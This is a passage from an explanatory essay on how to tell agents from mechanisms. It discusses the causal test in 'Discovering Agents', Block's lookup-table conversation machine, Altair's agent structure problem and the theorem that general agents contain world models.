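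The paper uses the rock to criticise Orseau and colleagues, whose test considers only a system's actual behaviour and so might misclassify the rock as an agent. This seems unfair, since the rock can be described very briefly as a device ("it stays where it is"), and their test would probably favour that description. The paper's other criticism is stronger. If a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour takes one bit to record, and attributing a goal to the system can't shorten that record. The causal test avoids this problem by collecting the system's choices under several conditions. But an observer could also try to compress those choices, so the two approaches can use the same evidence.

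In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Because of ice, it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter reduces the chance of cheese on the right to 0.1, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should go left. It should also go left if only the ice changes, becoming so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. If the experimenter makes both changes, right is best again. A mouse that always goes right does as well as any other in the original set-up, so the experimenter has to change the set-up to find out whether the mouse adapts.

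The mouse must also have a chance to find out about each change, so the experimenter keeps the new conditions in place for many rounds and measures the mouse's choices once it has stopped learning. Changing a single round without warning would test nothing, because even a clever mouse could not prepare for it.

To find out what the mouse is adapting for, the experimenter cuts links between causes and effects. First, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese at random, wherever it ends up. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Next, the experimenter restores that link and carries the mouse to a random side, whatever it chooses. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been choosing a side for the sake of the result. The procedure then labels the mouse's choice as a decision and getting the cheese as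 its utility.

The paper proves that the procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form a single connected group, separate from those of other agents.
- Every agent responds optimally to every change.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The experimenter can impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes.

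The fourth assumption limits what the proof can show because it excludes anything that adapts in the right way without being an agent's decision. Mistaking such a thing for a decision is the kind of error an observer would most like to catch. The first assumption fails when a person and a robot share a goal, and the procedure then labels them as one agent.

### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler. An ordinary thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room is cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. By this definition the thermostat is not an agent, although Dennett allowed it a few simple beliefs. Its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so *Discovering Agents* counts the thermostat as an agent when the process that created it is included. The paper likewise counts the training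 process of a policy as an agent, but generally not the policy itself if it stops changing after training.

The robot that turns at walls also fails the test, since it would keep turning right even if turning right began to cause collisions. A chess engine with fixed weights fails too, because it would still play to checkmate its opponent if the rules changed so that the checkmated player wins.

The result for the engine is hard to accept, because it adapts its moves to any opponent and position, and most people would say it is playing to win. It can't adapt to new rules, but many people can't adapt to some changes either. How flexible a system has to be to count as an agent therefore depends on which changes the experimenter tries.

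Including the creation process has the opposite problem, because too many things then count as agents. When a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, one of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. By the same reasoning, a rock in a pipe is part of an agent if a plumber chose it to fit but not if it rolled there, even though it now behaves the same way in both cases. The author hopes to define "proper agents", which adapt by themselves, as humans can without evolving again.

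The test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose a thermostat runs the heater for a few minutes every morning and reverses its rule for the day if the room gets colder. It would adapt if the heater were replaced with a cooler, and the extra rule might take 20 bits. Few people would say that those 20 bits turn a mechanism into an agent. The thermostat would still fail after other changes, such as making the heater work only at night, but a designer could add a rule for that too.

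The result also depends on which variables the observer models. The paper acknowledges that if the model leaves out a decision but includes its effects, the procedure labels the effects as decisions. For example, an observer who studies several generations of thermostats without noticing their designers might label each thermostat's switching as a decision.

One critic added that an observer must already know what counts as a system's policy before testing whether it adapts. The paper's author agreed that the method relies on dividing the variables this way, but replied that a natural division follows from the ordinary variables when the same situation repeats many times. Asked separately how much computation the procedure needs, the author said that the work's main value is conceptual, because describing an experiment that is possible in principle clarifies questions about agency even if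 nobody can run it in practice.

### Block's conversation machine

A large enough table can pass any finite set of such tests. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold any typed conversation lasting up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's contributions are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

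Block imagines a machine that would reply sensibly to anything a person might type, including things nobody ever types. He thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that two systems can be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in whether they are intelligent because they process information differently.

Block's argument is about intelligence, but it also applies to tests for agents. He extends it from conversation to all behaviour. An intelligent being, he argues, could have senses with a finite number of possible readings, so programmers could in principle list every sequence of readings in a table. The table could include the readings a thermostat would get after someone replaced its heater, with the right response to each. It would then pass the causal test for every change its programmers had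 foreseen.

Block also gives a chess example that needs no enormous table. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the reply back to the first, and so on. On either board, an observer who assumes Jones is trying to win can predict his moves as well as a grandmaster's. The observer could expose him by replacing one grandmaster with a beginner, because Jones would then play like a beginner on the other board.

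*Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) disputes Block's conclusion. It argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, makes it unintelligent, and that the example therefore supports a form of behaviourism. But Block allows the programmers to use whatever replies a particular person would give. If they succeed, it is hard to see what in an hour's conversation could show that the machine is unintelligent.

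A more obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block assumes that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it. An observer who wants the most likely explanation of a good conversation can still ignore the possibility that it came from the table.

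Some AI researchers would exclude the table by defining intelligence to require that a system respond sensibly without its use of resources growing exponentially. Block answers that this requirement makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. The requirement might also exclude people, if human thinking only postpones exponential growth for long enough to be useful. And it would include a machine that copies a person by calculating the movements of every particle in that person's body, which Block doesn't consider intelligent either.

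Kolmogorov complexity can't distinguish a lookup table from a person who would give the same replies, because it depends only on behaviour. The same shortest program reproduces both, however much tape the machine uses. To exclude the table because of its size, an observer needs to know how long the system's own program is.

### A limit on the length of the policy

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair asks when agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. He calls a system's behaviour agent-like if it steers the world towards a narrow target in many different environments. His working idea of agent-like structure has three parts: a model of the world that improves with observation, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a representation of the system's values that is used to pick the preferred result.

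Altair imagines running every possible policy in every environment in some class and discarding the policies that perform badly. Lookup tables would pass this test, because any policy that performs well has a table version that performs equally well. So he also discards every policy whose description is longer than some limit. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. With four possible observations at each step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 observations. A shorter equivalent policy has to exploit some regularity in the table, and the hope is that a strict enough limit leaves only policies with agent-like structure.

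The limit can't be too strict, or it would exclude agents as well. In the maze example, a limit of 1,100 bits excludes any table that covers six mazes and keeps the 1,002-bit planner, but it also keeps many shorter policies that have no planner. Altair's example is the rule "stay against the left wall". A robot following this rule always reaches the end of a maze without loops. It may explore many dead ends, but it performs perfectly if the observer measures only whether it arrives. In a maze with loops it can go round in circles, so the environments have to be varied enough to make such shortcuts fail.

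Excluding lookup tables is only a first step towards identifying agents, because a short program can replace an enormous table without having goals. A table for adding any two ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰ entries, while the method children learn at school fits in a few lines of code, and nobody thinks an addition program is an agent.

Altair's second way to exclude tables is to enlarge the class of environments after choosing the policies. A finite table has no rows for situations its makers did not foresee, but a planner may still work in them. This resembles the many-mazes comparison, but it tests performance instead of comparing lengths.

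He wants a formula for the minimum agent-like structure a policy must have, given how long it has run, how far it falls short of the best possible performance and how long its description is. He led a team of six that worked on the problem for a few hours a week in early 2024, but they did not find a theorem. He doesn't yet call the idea a conjecture, because most of its terms, including "degree of agent structure", are still undefined. He accepts that it may be false, and that some policies could perform perfectly without any agent-like structure.

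### Reading a world model from choices

One weaker result on Altair's list is that policies that perform well end up containing a model of their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. The proof applies to environments with finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully. The agent has at least two possible actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another doesn't change over time. The observer gives the agent a goal, and the agent follows a deterministic policy for it.

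A goal can have several steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also allow alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The number of steps is the goal's depth. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. They make no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions.

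Their proof uses the agent's choices to measure the environment. Suppose a door opens 70 percent of the time when a robot pushes it. The observer gives the robot a goal that involves pushing the door 100 times and lets it pursue one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The observer sets up these alternatives so that the robot's actions reveal which one it is pursuing. A capable robot pursues "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. It switches near r = 70, so the observer can infer, without watching anyone push the door, that it opens about 70 percent of the time.

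By repeating this for every state and action, the observer obtains a model of the whole environment. If the true probability of some transition is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event has a probability of one half and the agent always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. If the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible success rate, the maximum error at depth 51 rises to 0.14. So even a fairly unreliable agent must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. The model may still be inaccurate for rare events, because a small absolute error can be much larger than the probability itself.

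The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only have to bring about something at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even if it acts perfectly, an observer can't use its policy to usefully narrow down the probabilities. An observer would learn equally little from a thermostat that only compares the present temperature with the setting. A chess engine doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions either, since it pursues one goal and can't accept others.

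Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in a generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about their models. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything, and shows that goals made up of only two different subgoals are enough.

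Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a world model from an agent's policy, but they say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and every history would meet all their conditions and "contain" a world model in the same sense. Their theorem also assumes a system that already pursues the goals it is given, so it can't show which systems have goals.

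It does supply part of what Shah asked for. If a system reliably reaches many different goals that each take many steps, its policy contains enough information about the environment to plan for other goals. Whether the system would use that information for a new goal depends on how it computes its actions. According to Richens and colleagues, the system must also know which variables cause which to cope with a changed environment.
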